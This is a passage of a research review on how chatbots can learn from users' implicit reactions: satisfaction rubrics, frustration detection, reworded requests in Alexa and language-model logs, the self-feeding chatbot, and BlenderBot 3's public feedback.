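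In the Copilot rubrics, GPT-4's signs of satisfaction included thanks, follow-up questions, accepting a suggestion and sharing personal details. Its signs of dissatisfaction included repeating a request, pointing out an error that the chatbot doesn't acknowledge, and ending the conversation abruptly. A polite, cooperative correction of the chatbot's mistake counts as satisfaction, which makes sense as a measure of the user's attitude but would be backwards as a measure of the answer's quality. "Does the rent include heating?" would probably count as a curious follow-up under the Copilot rubric, and so as positive, but it is negative in the classification by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. In the rubric that SPUR derived for a booking assistant, having to ask for basic details is a sign of dissatisfaction.

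Lin and colleagues compared SPUR with other methods when few rated conversations were available for training. They used 400 conversations from Copilot and 5% of the data from three other collections, covering a booking assistant (MWOZ), a general task assistant (SGD) and movie recommendations (ReDial). The satisfaction labels for those three came from USS. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, weighted by how common each label is.

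| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two rated examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| Regression on text embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| ASAP, an earlier neural model | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| A reward model from RLHF | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

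On Copilot, a simple regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) came within about two points of SPUR, so SPUR's clearest advantage there was its explanations. With up to 90,000 training conversations, a model that combined embeddings with the rubric scores did best. Lin and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor results to training on feedback from people who weren't in the conversation, but they tested only one such model.

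They also trained lightweight classifiers to copy GPT-4's decisions on two rubric items, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on live Copilot traffic for a week. Users gave more of their positive feedback through the thumb buttons and more of their negative feedback in words. A satisfaction estimator trained on thumbs would therefore learn from a different mix of reactions than one trained on messages, even in the same product.

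### After SPUR

SPUR predicts only satisfied or dissatisfied, while most turns in a dataset like USS are neither. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) retested it with a neutral class, assigned whenever SPUR's score was close to zero. SPUR's results on the three task-oriented collections then ranged from 32 to 67 out of 100, depending on the collection and the measure. The test was harsh because SPUR was not designed for it, but a developer scoring a whole log would need the neutral class. Other researchers have nonetheless used SPUR to measure satisfaction. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) used its score to study how a mismatch in expertise between user and chatbot affects the user's experience, and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) used a SPUR-style rubric as a baseline for estimating satisfaction with single answers.

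Other researchers ask a language model for a score. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had a DeepSeek reasoning model rate answers in programming conversations from 1 to 5, and manual review agreed in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers combined their own view of the answer's quality with the user's positive or negative wording, so the high agreement doesn't show that the model can tell an answer the user disliked from one that was wrong.

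*BoRP* (2026) estimates satisfaction with a session from a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing the conversation. It does not ask for a written verdict because LLM judges tend to give middling scores. The method is meant for comparing two versions of a product on all of its traffic. According to the paper, the usual substitutes are flawed because a long session can mean absorption or confusion, and whether users come back is known too late to guide quick changes.

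The largest published application is at OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. Language models classified the messages, so no researcher read them, and one classifier measured user satisfaction. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), positive follow-ups outnumbered negative ones by more than four to one by mid-2025. The ratio was highest for conversations about self-expression, at seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

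These ratios probably reflect politeness as well as quality. Someone talking about their feelings may be more likely to say thank you than someone debugging a script. While the ratio was rising, non-work messages also grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. If people are warmer outside work, this shift could explain some of the improvement.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with direct ratings from users. Both were higher on average for messages asking for information or advice than for messages asking for something to be produced, such as an email or a piece of code. This offers some reassurance about the general direction of the scores, but agreement between averages for broad groups of messages doesn't establish that the classifier would usually give a bad score to an answer that got a thumbs-down.

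The four-to-one ratio seems inconsistent with public chat logs, where complaints far outnumber thanks, and with *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which found friction in 49.7% of 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference. The Claude study used a language model to detect any difficulty in a conversation, including misunderstandings, wrong outputs and repeated clarification. A conversation can contain a misunderstanding and still end with thanks, and the study separately classified whether the friction was productive.

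### Detecting frustration

Work on frustration tries to detect when a user is about to give up, often so that a company can transfer the conversation to a human agent. Sun and colleagues studied shopping dialogues and found that when the system failed to understand, about 64% of users supplied more information, 17% switched to a human agent and 10% left. Most users who are misunderstood therefore write something that looks like an ordinary next message.

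*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), a study of task-oriented systems, used a language model to look for two kinds of evidence of frustration. One was open hostility, such as swearing or complaints about the system. The other was behaviour that could occur without negative words, such as repeating a request, rejecting suggestions or going on at length without getting the task done. The second kind catches users who stay polite, but it makes the label cover task failure as well as mood, so a patient user in a long, unresolved conversation could count as frustrated.

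*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) checked its detector against users' own reports of dissatisfaction rather than an outsider's guess. Dissatisfaction was only partly detectable from the next message. The results suggest that a change from the user's earlier behavior or writing can be a useful clue. A curt "ok" would then count for more from a user who had been writing full sentences than from one who always writes tersely.

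Speech carries information that a transcript loses. Ward, Avila and Alarcon (2021), in *Towards Continuous Estimation of Dissatisfaction in Spoken Dialog*, predicted dissatisfaction from prosody (features such as pitch and rhythm) in recorded conversations between people. They scored 0.62 against a baseline of 0.39 on a version of the F1 score that heavily penalizes false alarms. Users can also dislike how a voice assistant sounds even when its answers are correct. Among 621 cases of dissatisfaction with audio models in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), 42.8% mentioned a robotic or unnatural speaking style and 23.7% a failure to carry out the task.

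Current voice models make little use of tone. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight of them on synthetic speech in a mildly frustrated voice. None reported the frustration unless the words also expressed it, although seven detected strong, acted anger. In the two models whose internals could be inspected, the hidden states registered the mild frustration, but the signal faded before the answer.

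## What does a repeated or reworded request show?

A reworded request can both mark a failure and show what the user wanted, as reworded queries did for search engines. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa later learned from the reworded requests of millions of customers. Rewordings are harder to interpret when people talk to language models, because users also reword a request when it was vague or when they have changed their minds.

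### Correcting a machine by voice

People who called early telephone systems often had to correct them. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) studied 152 dialogues between 39 students and TOOT, an experimental service that gave train times. The students tried to correct an earlier failure in 672 of their 2,328 turns (29%).

If TOOT failed on "I want to go to Boston on Sunday", the caller might repeat the sentence, paraphrase it ("To Boston on Sunday"), drop a detail ("I want to go to Boston") or add one ("To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m."). Repetitions made up 39% of corrections, dropped details 32%, paraphrases 19% and added details 8%. The type of correction depended partly on TOOT's last message. When TOOT said it couldn't understand and asked the caller to repeat, 59% of corrections were repetitions. When it had misheard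 the caller, 40% of corrections dropped a detail.

When callers corrected TOOT, their speech was also longer and louder, reached a higher pitch and followed longer pauses. Litman and colleagues cite earlier work, including Levow's *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialogue* (1998), as evidence that this emphatic style leads to further errors because speech recognizers were not well adapted to it. In their own data, TOOT got 70% of the audibly emphatic corrections wrong and 52% of the others. Repeated attempts also tended to go worse. TOOT's average error on the content of a correction was 43% for the first attempt, 57% for the second and 63% for the third, although it did not rise steadily after that. The last attempt in a chain of corrections is therefore not reliably the best.

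A program could detect many corrections automatically. The best classifier was wrong 15.7% of the time, compared with 29% for always guessing "not a correction". A classifier that used only the speech recognizer's output and confidence, without the pitch or loudness of the voice, did about as well.

### Replacing requests that tend to fail

When an Alexa customer says "play imagine dragons", the speech recognizer may produce "play maj and dragons", and Alexa then can't find the artist. Some customers give up, some ask for something else, and some say the name again more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from the customers who try again. It learns which request tends to succeed after "play maj and dragons" and substitutes it when any customer's request is transcribed that way,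 without asking the customer to confirm.

They took three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between requests. They then replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play music, album name: despicable me", so that different wordings with the same meaning counted together. A session counted as a failure if the customer interrupted with something like "stop", or left after Alexa had failed to handle the request. All other sessions counted as successes.

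Together, the sessions form a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. The states here are the interpretations, plus two end states for success and failure. If a customer's request has interpretation $s$, the system scores each possible replacement $t$ as follows:

$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\ \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$$

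Here $P(\text{success} \mid t)$ is the chance that a session ends successfully right after $t$, and $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the chance that a customer who starts at $s$ is at $t$ after $n$ steps. The system picks the interpretation with the highest score. If $s$ itself scores highest, the system leaves the request unchanged.

Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions in which customers try to play the album *Despicable Me*. The failed interpretation, F, was followed once by F again, once by each of two other interpretations (A and B), and once by failure, so each of these steps has a probability of 1/4. A customer who returns to F faces the same four possibilities, so A, B and failure are eventually equally likely, at 1/3 each. Both A and B always led to "play despicable me", which always succeeded. That request therefore scores 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, while F scores 0 because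 no customer succeeded with it directly, so the system should replace F with "play despicable me". In practice, the system required more customers and interactions before using such estimates.

Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and found 93.4% accurate. A neural network trained to generate successful rewordings scored 55.2% on the same requests. In a test on live traffic lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Three months after the release, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved results for every one that significantly worsened them.

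Some of the bad rewrites came from customers who had changed their minds. The system turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that for a time the original request often failed, so customers settled for something similar. Pooling data from millions of customers doesn't remove this error, because many of them may settle for the same substitute. To catch such errors, the system used a blocklist of rewrites that had performed worse than the original request.

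A system that fixes failures also changes the log it learns from. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", a common mishearing of a request for Lorde's song "Team". Once the system rewrites it correctly, customers stop rewording it. "Play theme" then looks like a successful request, so the system drops the rewrite, the failures return and the cycle repeats. Treating every rewrite as if the customer had said it causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly turns "play la da dee" into "play lady", customers object, which makes the original request look defective.

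To solve this, they compared how well a request did with and without the rewrite, and counted the rewrite as part of the chain only to the extent that it helped. This reduced defects by up to 31% relative to the earlier model. A chatbot that trains repeatedly on its own log could have the same problem, since the lack of complaints about an answer may depend on a fix that the next round of training could undo.

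### Moving the label to the failed request

Alexa's language understanding component assigns each request a domain such as music, an intent such as playing a song, and details such as the artist. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used rewordings to retrain this component to interpret the original request correctly. They combined detectors of dissatisfaction and rephrasing. Possible signs of dissatisfaction include interruptions, phrases such as "I said" and system error messages. Both detectors had F1 scores only a little above 0.70, so their labels contained many mistakes.

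Park and colleagues assume that if a customer rephrases a failed request in the same session and the new version works, the interpretation of the new version is also correct for the failed one. In one example, a customer said "Show me d. c. universe" and Alexa said it didn't see that title. The customer then said "I want to watch d. c. universe", and Alexa found it. The interpretation that worked becomes the training label for "Show me d. c. universe". In their tests, the original component looked for the title in the wrong type of media, and the retrained one chose the right type.

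The full method has three steps:

1. **Choosing failures to fix.** A model learns to predict failures from the information available to the language understanding component. Failures that it predicts confidently are more likely to be ones the component could learn to avoid. Annotators attributed 14.3% of all detected failures to misinterpretation, compared with 39.0% of those the model selected.
2. **Finding the correct label.** A second model trains on more than 8 million pairs of a failed request and its successful rephrasing. It learns to accept the interpretation that worked and reject the alternatives. It can then suggest a label for a failed request that nobody rephrased.
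3. **Retraining.** Park and colleagues sampled more than 10 million requests, relabeled over 300,000 of them and kept the existing labels for the rest. They trained a small model on this data to reorder the component's list of possible interpretations.

The retrained system chose the same interpretations as the old one over 99% of the time. Among 2,000 requests that the two interpreted differently, annotators preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196, and rated most of the others as equally good. In a test on over 100 million live requests covering about 20 intents, the share of defective requests fell from 72.9% to 42.2% where the interpretations differed. However, the detector that identified these defects had also supplied the training labels, so the annotators' comparison is better evidence of how much the interpretations improved.

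Both Alexa systems had advantages that a general chatbot lacks. Many customers gave the same short commands, and a limited set of interpretations could serve as labels. A chatbot user may ask for a cover letter or an explanation of a contract, and such requests have no standard label that developers could copy from the reworded request to the original. Developers can instead treat the later answer as better than the earlier one, but only if they know why the user reworded the request.

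### Rewording a request to a language model

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how people and chatbots reach a shared understanding and what happens when they don't. Like Don-Yehiya and colleagues, they separate rewordings from direct corrections. They count a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?" as a sign of success, because the user is building on the answer.

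Users sometimes retry a request in a new conversation, which an analysis of single conversations misses. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. Without user identifiers, the two conversations would look unrelated, and the first might look like a success that ended without comment.

Shaikh and colleagues also found that failures tend to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages in a conversation were labeled as addressing a failure. After one such message, the chance that the user's next message would also address a failure was 30%. In logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Because nearly a third of these users were still trying to fix something, it isn't safe to assume that the answer after a rewording is the better one. The figures don't prove that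 one failure causes the next, since difficult tasks cause trouble throughout a conversation and may explain part of the pattern.

Some rewordings are predictable before the chatbot has answered. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the next message would address a failure, clear up an ambiguity or build on the answer. Its score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is weak but suggests that some of the cause lies in the request. Messages with a high predicted chance of failure included "I need to remove a heart" and code pasted without instructions. A chatbot could ask what the user wants in these cases, but the language models in the study asked for clarification in only about 2% of their turns.

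Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of giving the details of a request gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and later adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

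A message can look like a correction even when the previous answer was reasonable, as in the snowball problem. Three hours is the right answer before the user mentions melting. With melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. If a log contains the answer "three hours" followed by "The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes", a detector might label the answer a mistake.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores fell by 39% when the information arrived in pieces. When the same pieces came in a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. Results also varied more,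 and the best and worst runs for the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. One failed conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually handles a request.

Restating the whole request at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 points when the information came in pieces, 76.6 when the user then repeated everything in a final message, and 90.9 when the same information came in one message at the start of a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to combine their requirements and start again. Developers could do something similar with a log by combining the user's messages into one request and generating a fresh answer, which may be a better training example than the one the user eventually received.

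The users in these conversations are simulated and don't behave like most people. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that they don't correct the model's wrong assumptions, and finds that rewriting the input to recover the user's intent restores much of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues argue that their setup is easier than real use, because every simulated conversation eventually contains all the necessary information. It is therefore uncertain how large the effect is with real users. Training can reduce the effect, at least on the benchmark. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026), a method that also rewards a model for holding back when it can't yet answer improved the result from 62.6% to 75.1%.

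### Four readings of the same rewording

Suppose the tenant from the lease example asks the chatbot for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, then asks again. The second request could have at least four explanations, which have different consequences for training.

| Reading | What the tenant might write | How the reaction could be used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer was bad | "I asked for a letter, not advice" | Prefer the later answer to the earlier one |
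| The request was vague | "Write a letter about the boiler. It broke on Monday and I want a rent reduction" | Train on the fuller request; for the original, a clarifying question may be the best answer |
| The user changed their mind | "Actually, write a text to a plumber" | Draw no comparison between the answers |
| The user wants a second version | "Write another letter about the boiler" | Don't count the first answer as a failure |

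If a repeated or reworded request adds no information, the chatbot already had what it needed, and its first answer probably fell short. If the new request adds a fact or a limit, the first answer may have been a sensible guess. For example, if a user asks for a letter and mentions a rent reduction only in the second request, treating the second letter as the better answer to the first request would teach the model to invent a rent reduction that nobody had mentioned. To check where a detail came from, a developer can give the model only the original request several times. If the detail never appears, it probably came from the user.

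A change in what the user asks for suggests a change of mind but doesn't prove one. In another of Park and colleagues' examples, a customer asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there were no missions near Long Beach, California. The customer then asked for the weather in San Diego. Mission Beach is a neighborhood of San Diego, and the new name repaired the failure, but a rule that treated every new place name as a new request would have discarded this pair. With *Carter Four*, the new name meant a different album. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the subject as well as comparing the words.

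Requests for a second version are easiest to recognize when the user writes "another" or "give me more options". If the tenant repeats the request for a letter word for word, the developer has to look at the first answer. A list of tenants' rights would suggest that the chatbot failed, while a good letter would suggest that the tenant wanted an alternative. People also often want several versions of a letter or a poem, but rarely of a train time. Park and colleagues require a dissatisfaction detector to flag the earlier request as well, which should exclude many of these cases, but not customers who were dissatisfied and then settled for something else.

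The user's reaction to the later answer is further evidence of whether the rewording fixed the problem. Thanks make it more likely that it did, and another rewording makes it less likely. Even people who read the whole conversation can disagree about what a message was for. When three members of Shaikh and colleagues' team labeled the same conversations, much of their early disagreement was about whether a user was asking a question to clear something up or to get more information. After discussion and relabeling, they reached an average kappa of 0.71, and a language model labeling the same messages made further errors.

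## How did the self-feeding chatbot learn from its own conversations?

Amazon's systems learned from customers who happened to reword a failed request. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that can also ask users for corrections. It estimates from each message whether the user is satisfied, and learns to imitate the messages of satisfied users. When a user seems dissatisfied, it asks what it should have said and learns from the answer. Earlier researchers, including Jason Weston from the same team, had worked on parts of this method.

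### Learning by predicting the reply

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) had shown that a model can learn from a teacher's replies even without a score. The teacher was a program that asked questions about short stories. In one story, Mary goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen, and the teacher asks "Where is Mary?" If the model answers "bedroom", the teacher replies "No, the answer is kitchen." Weston trained the model to predict the teacher's replies, a method called forward prediction.

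This helps the model answer questions because it can't predict whether a "yes" or a "no" is coming unless it knows the right answer. The model first gives every candidate answer a probability. It then attaches a marker to the answer that the learner actually gave, and predicts the teacher's reply from the combination:

$$o = \sum_{a} p_a\,\big(y_a + \beta\,[a = a_{\text{given}}]\big)$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$, $y_a$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer, and $\beta$ is the marker, which the model also learns. The bracket equals 1 for the answer the learner gave and 0 for all others. Suppose the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 90% and "bedroom" 2%. If the learner said "kitchen", the marker enters the sum at 90% of its strength, and the model can learn that a strong marker precedes replies like "Yes, that's right!" If the learner said "bedroom", the marker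 enters at only 2%, which makes a "No" more likely. After training, a developer can remove the layers that predict replies and use the rest to answer questions.

Weston tested this on recorded answers that were right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. When the teacher's replies to wrong answers included the correct one, forward prediction reached 98% to 100% accuracy at all three levels without any rewards. A model that imitated only rewarded answers had nothing to learn from and scored between 20% and 29%. When the replies contained only a yes or a no, forward prediction scored 93% if half the recorded answers were right and 30% if 1% were. Much of the useful information was therefore in the corrections, which came from a simulated teacher that always had the correct answer.

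In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) replaced the program with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 questions about movies, had it answer 10,000 more, and paid workers to write a response to each answer. The model scored 33.3% on new questions with the first 1,000 examples alone and 43.1% when it also learned to predict the workers' responses. Adding a reward for every correct answer raised this only to 44.1%. However, the workers could see the correct answers as they wrote.

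Forward prediction could also break down when a model trained repeatedly on replies to its own answers. In one simulation, accuracy fell from 100% in the third round to 30% in the fourth. By then the model was making so few mistakes that it saw almost no negative replies, and it learned to predict the same reply every time. Balancing the kinds of reply in the training data kept accuracy at about 97%. A chatbot that improves until few users complain could have a similar problem.

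In a companion paper, *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), the same team let the learner ask for help. It could ask what a misspelled question meant, which fact was relevant, or what the answer was. Learners that could ask did better, in simulation and with Mechanical Turk workers. But the questions were about movies, and a database could confirm the answers. In casual conversation many replies are acceptable, so it is harder to tell when the chatbot needs help.

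### Three tasks and one rule

The self-feeding chatbot does not write its own sentences. It ranks 127,712 replies that people wrote in earlier conversations and sends the one that best fits the last two messages, its own and the user's. Hancock and colleagues trained it on three tasks:

1. **Dialogue.** The model learns to pick the reply that a person gave at that point in a conversation. The 131,438 initial examples came from PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations in which pairs of paid workers get to know each other.
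2. **Satisfaction.** A separate model learns to estimate, from 0 to 1, how satisfied the user is. Workers chatted with an early version of the bot and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 counted as dissatisfied and ratings of 3 to 5 as satisfied. Hancock and colleagues discarded the 2s to separate the classes more clearly, and used only 1,000 labels for training.
3. **Feedback.** The model learns to predict what the user will say when the bot asks for a correction. It uses the same network as the dialogue task, with a special token marking these responses as feedback.

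Once the bot is in use, each user message becomes a new dialogue example if the satisfaction estimate is above 0.5, and the conversation continues. If the estimate is below 0.5, the bot replies "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", stores the user's answer as a feedback example, and asks for a new topic. Developers periodically retrain the model on everything it has collected.

In one of the published conversations, a worker asked the bot about its last mistake. The bot replied that it had a toothpick business, and the worker objected, "that's not what i asked." When the bot asked what it could have said, the worker wrote "told me about a recent mistake." The new training example pairs that sentence with the original question and leaves out the toothpick reply and the objection. The model therefore learns what the user wanted it to say and, unlike Weston's model, doesn't learn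 to predict a reaction to its own bad answer.

The worker's sentence describes a good reply but would make no sense as one. Hancock and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 feedback responses into four kinds:

| Kind | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim: a reply the bot could have sent as it stands | 53.0% | "my favorite food is pizza" |
| Suggestion: contains such a reply | 24.5% | "you could say hey, i'm 30. how old are you?" |
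| Instructions: describes a reply | 14.5% | "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" |
| Options: offers several replies | 8.0% | "you should have said new york, texas or maryland" |

The researchers didn't clean or rewrite the users' feedback. They reasoned that predicting "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" takes much the same understanding as answering the question. The bot also can't give such an instruction as a reply, because it chooses its replies only from the original conversations between people.

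### What the new examples added

Hancock and colleagues collected the data with a fairly weak bot, trained on only 20,000 of the PersonaChat examples. It gathered its first 40,000 feedback responses in 17,250 ten-turn conversations, so it asked for a correction more than twice per conversation on average. They retrained it on half of these responses and collected another 20,000. They also took 60,000 new dialogue examples from the logs. ParlAI, Facebook's software platform for dialogue research, hosts the data on a page titled *Self-feeding Chatbot*. The page has 131,923 such dialogue examples, over twice as many as the experiments used.

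To measure improvement, the researchers showed each model a conversation and 20 possible next replies. One was the reply a person had actually given, and the other 19 were random replies from other conversations. The table shows how often the model ranked the real reply first, as a percentage averaged over 20 training runs, where random guessing would score 5%.

| Added to the human conversations | 20,000 human examples | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
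| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 dialogue examples from use | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 60,000 feedback examples | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

The model trained on both human examples and examples from use did best in every column. The gain was 9.4 points with the fewest human examples and 1.6 points with the most. The model with the fewest human examples, plus 120,000 examples from use, scored about the same as a model with 40,000 more human examples and none from use, so an example from use helped roughly a third as much as a human one. Examples from use can still be worth using, since a company with a popular chatbot gets the conversations anyway.

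About 20,000 feedback examples helped as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, even though nearly half of the feedback examples weren't usable replies. Hancock and colleagues' explanation is that each feedback example corresponds to a mistake the bot made, while a satisfied user's message follows a reply that was already good enough.

Feedback was also slightly more useful when it came from a more recent version of the bot. With 20,000 human examples and 40,000 feedback examples, the model scored 37.1% if developers had retrained the bot halfway through collection and 36.7% if they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. Retraining made no difference to the value of the dialogue examples. The strongest model in the table learned from corrections of a much weaker bot's mistakes, so it might have gained more from corrections of its own mistakes.

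Hancock and colleagues imagined a deployed chatbot collecting 100 times as many examples as it started with. Their results give little reason to expect the dialogue examples to help much at that scale. With all 131,000 human examples, adding 20,000 dialogue examples from the chatbot's own conversations gave 45.5% and adding 60,000 gave 45.0%, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

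The ranking test is also an indirect measure of what a user would notice. It rewards a model for matching one person's actual reply, and the bot in use has to choose among far more than 20 candidates. When Hancock and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 10,000, the strongest model ranked the real reply first 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without the new examples. They did not report whether people preferred talking to the retrained bot.

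### Noticing a mistake

The loop depends on asking for feedback at the right moment. Hancock and colleagues tested two ways of asking when the model was uncertain which reply to send, one based on its confidence in its top reply and the other on the gap between its top two. They compared both with the satisfaction classifier and with six handwritten text patterns that matched phrases like "what do you mean?"

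| Method | Share of alarms that were right | Share of mistakes caught | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence in the top reply | 39% | 99% | 0.56 |
| Small gap between the top two replies | 38% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Text patterns | 91% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 labels | 84% | 84% | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 40,000 labels | 96% | 84% | 0.90 |

When the uncertainty methods caught nearly every mistake, most of their alarms were false. When Hancock and colleagues required at least half of the alarms to be right, the methods caught 4% of the mistakes. A bad model tends to be bad at detecting its own mistakes, and uncertainty often doesn't indicate a mistake. "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross" are both good answers to the same question, so a good model should assign substantial probability to both.

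The comparison favors the classifier in one respect, because it uses the user's reaction, while the uncertainty methods have to predict the mistake before the user reacts. See and Manning later had the same difficulty when they tried to predict complaints.

The classifier used in the loop, trained on 1,000 labels, missed about one mistake in six. In one conversation the worker wrote "that has nothing to do with what i said", and the bot went on to talk about straightening its hair. Under the rule, a missed complaint becomes an example for the bot to imitate. When Hancock and colleagues deliberately left the detected complaints in the dialogue data, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 human examples and by 0.6 points with 131,000.

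### Why the bot did not imitate itself

Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot to repeat replies that seemed to satisfy users, but this made the model worse. With 20,000 human examples, adding about 32,000 bot replies with estimated satisfaction above 0.5 cut accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%. Adding unfiltered bot replies cut it to 19.3%. With 131,000 human examples, the filtered replies still lowered accuracy by more than 4 points.

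The filter failed because a reply that draws no complaint isn't necessarily good. Hancock and colleagues then trained a classifier on more than 34,000 examples to pick out the replies that workers had rated 5. Even when it had to find just a tenth of them, at least 30% of its choices were wrong. People react to bad replies in a few recognizable ways, such as showing confusion or asking for clarification. A very good reply is followed by ordinary conversation, and recognizing one takes the same skill as choosing one, which the bot was still learning.

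Current language models give far better answers than this bot did, so training them to repeat their own replies may do less damage. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious with chat logs, where messages without a complaint are much more common than open praise.

### What changes for an assistant

Imitating satisfied users works only because both sides of a casual conversation have the same role. If a user says "wow that's interesting. i've never been to paris", a chatbot could say that too. But an assistant and its user have different roles, so an assistant that imitated the tenant in the lease example would learn to ask for summaries of leases. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether satisfied users' messages would help at all when the roles differ.

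They expect the feedback examples to remain usable, which seems right for some complaints. The tenant could easily explain that the summary should have been a single paragraph. But when the chatbot gets the notice period wrong, the tenant would find it much harder to answer "What should I have said instead?", having asked in order to find out. In casual conversation anyone can supply a better reply, and the bot could have used over half of the workers' responses word for word. An assistant's users would probably offer more instructions and fewer finished answers.

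The "users" were also paid workers, whom Hancock and colleagues told to talk as they would to someone they had just met. The bot offered them random words in case they needed a topic, and they had no goal of their own that a bad answer could frustrate. Paid workers have a reason to respond when the bot asks for corrections twice in ten turns, but ordinary users may close the window instead.

Hancock and colleagues kept the workers' typing errors, poor responses and misunderstandings in the data because they assumed most deployed chatbots would encounter similar noise. This accounts for careless users, but members of the public might also mislead a chatbot for fun, which the workers had little reason to do.

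## What happened when open-domain chatbots learned from the public?

An open-domain chatbot talks about any subject with anyone, so its developers can't control who tries to teach it or what they teach. Microsoft's Tay became the standard cautionary example in 2016, when members of the public deliberately tried to teach it bad behavior. The largest documented experiment since then is Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened to the public in August 2022, and its successor, BlenderBot 3x (2023). These systems are now so old that their error rates are of little use for judging current models. But Meta released the conversations, so researchers could compare users' reactions with independent ratings and test what a chatbot learns from different reactions.

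### What the public told BlenderBot 3

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a public website after agreeing that Meta might release their conversations, though they could opt out for any conversation. Every message from the bot had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who clicked thumbs-down chose a reason from a menu, and the bot apologized and sometimes asked, much as the self-feeding chatbot did, what it should have done better. Meta planned to retrain the model on large batches of conversations rather than have it learn while it talked, which left time to filter them.

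Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that the deployment produced over 353,000 conversations, with more than 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analyzed the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. In that period, 31% of users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down at least once, but they rated only about one bot message in 25. Likes and dislikes were roughly balanced.

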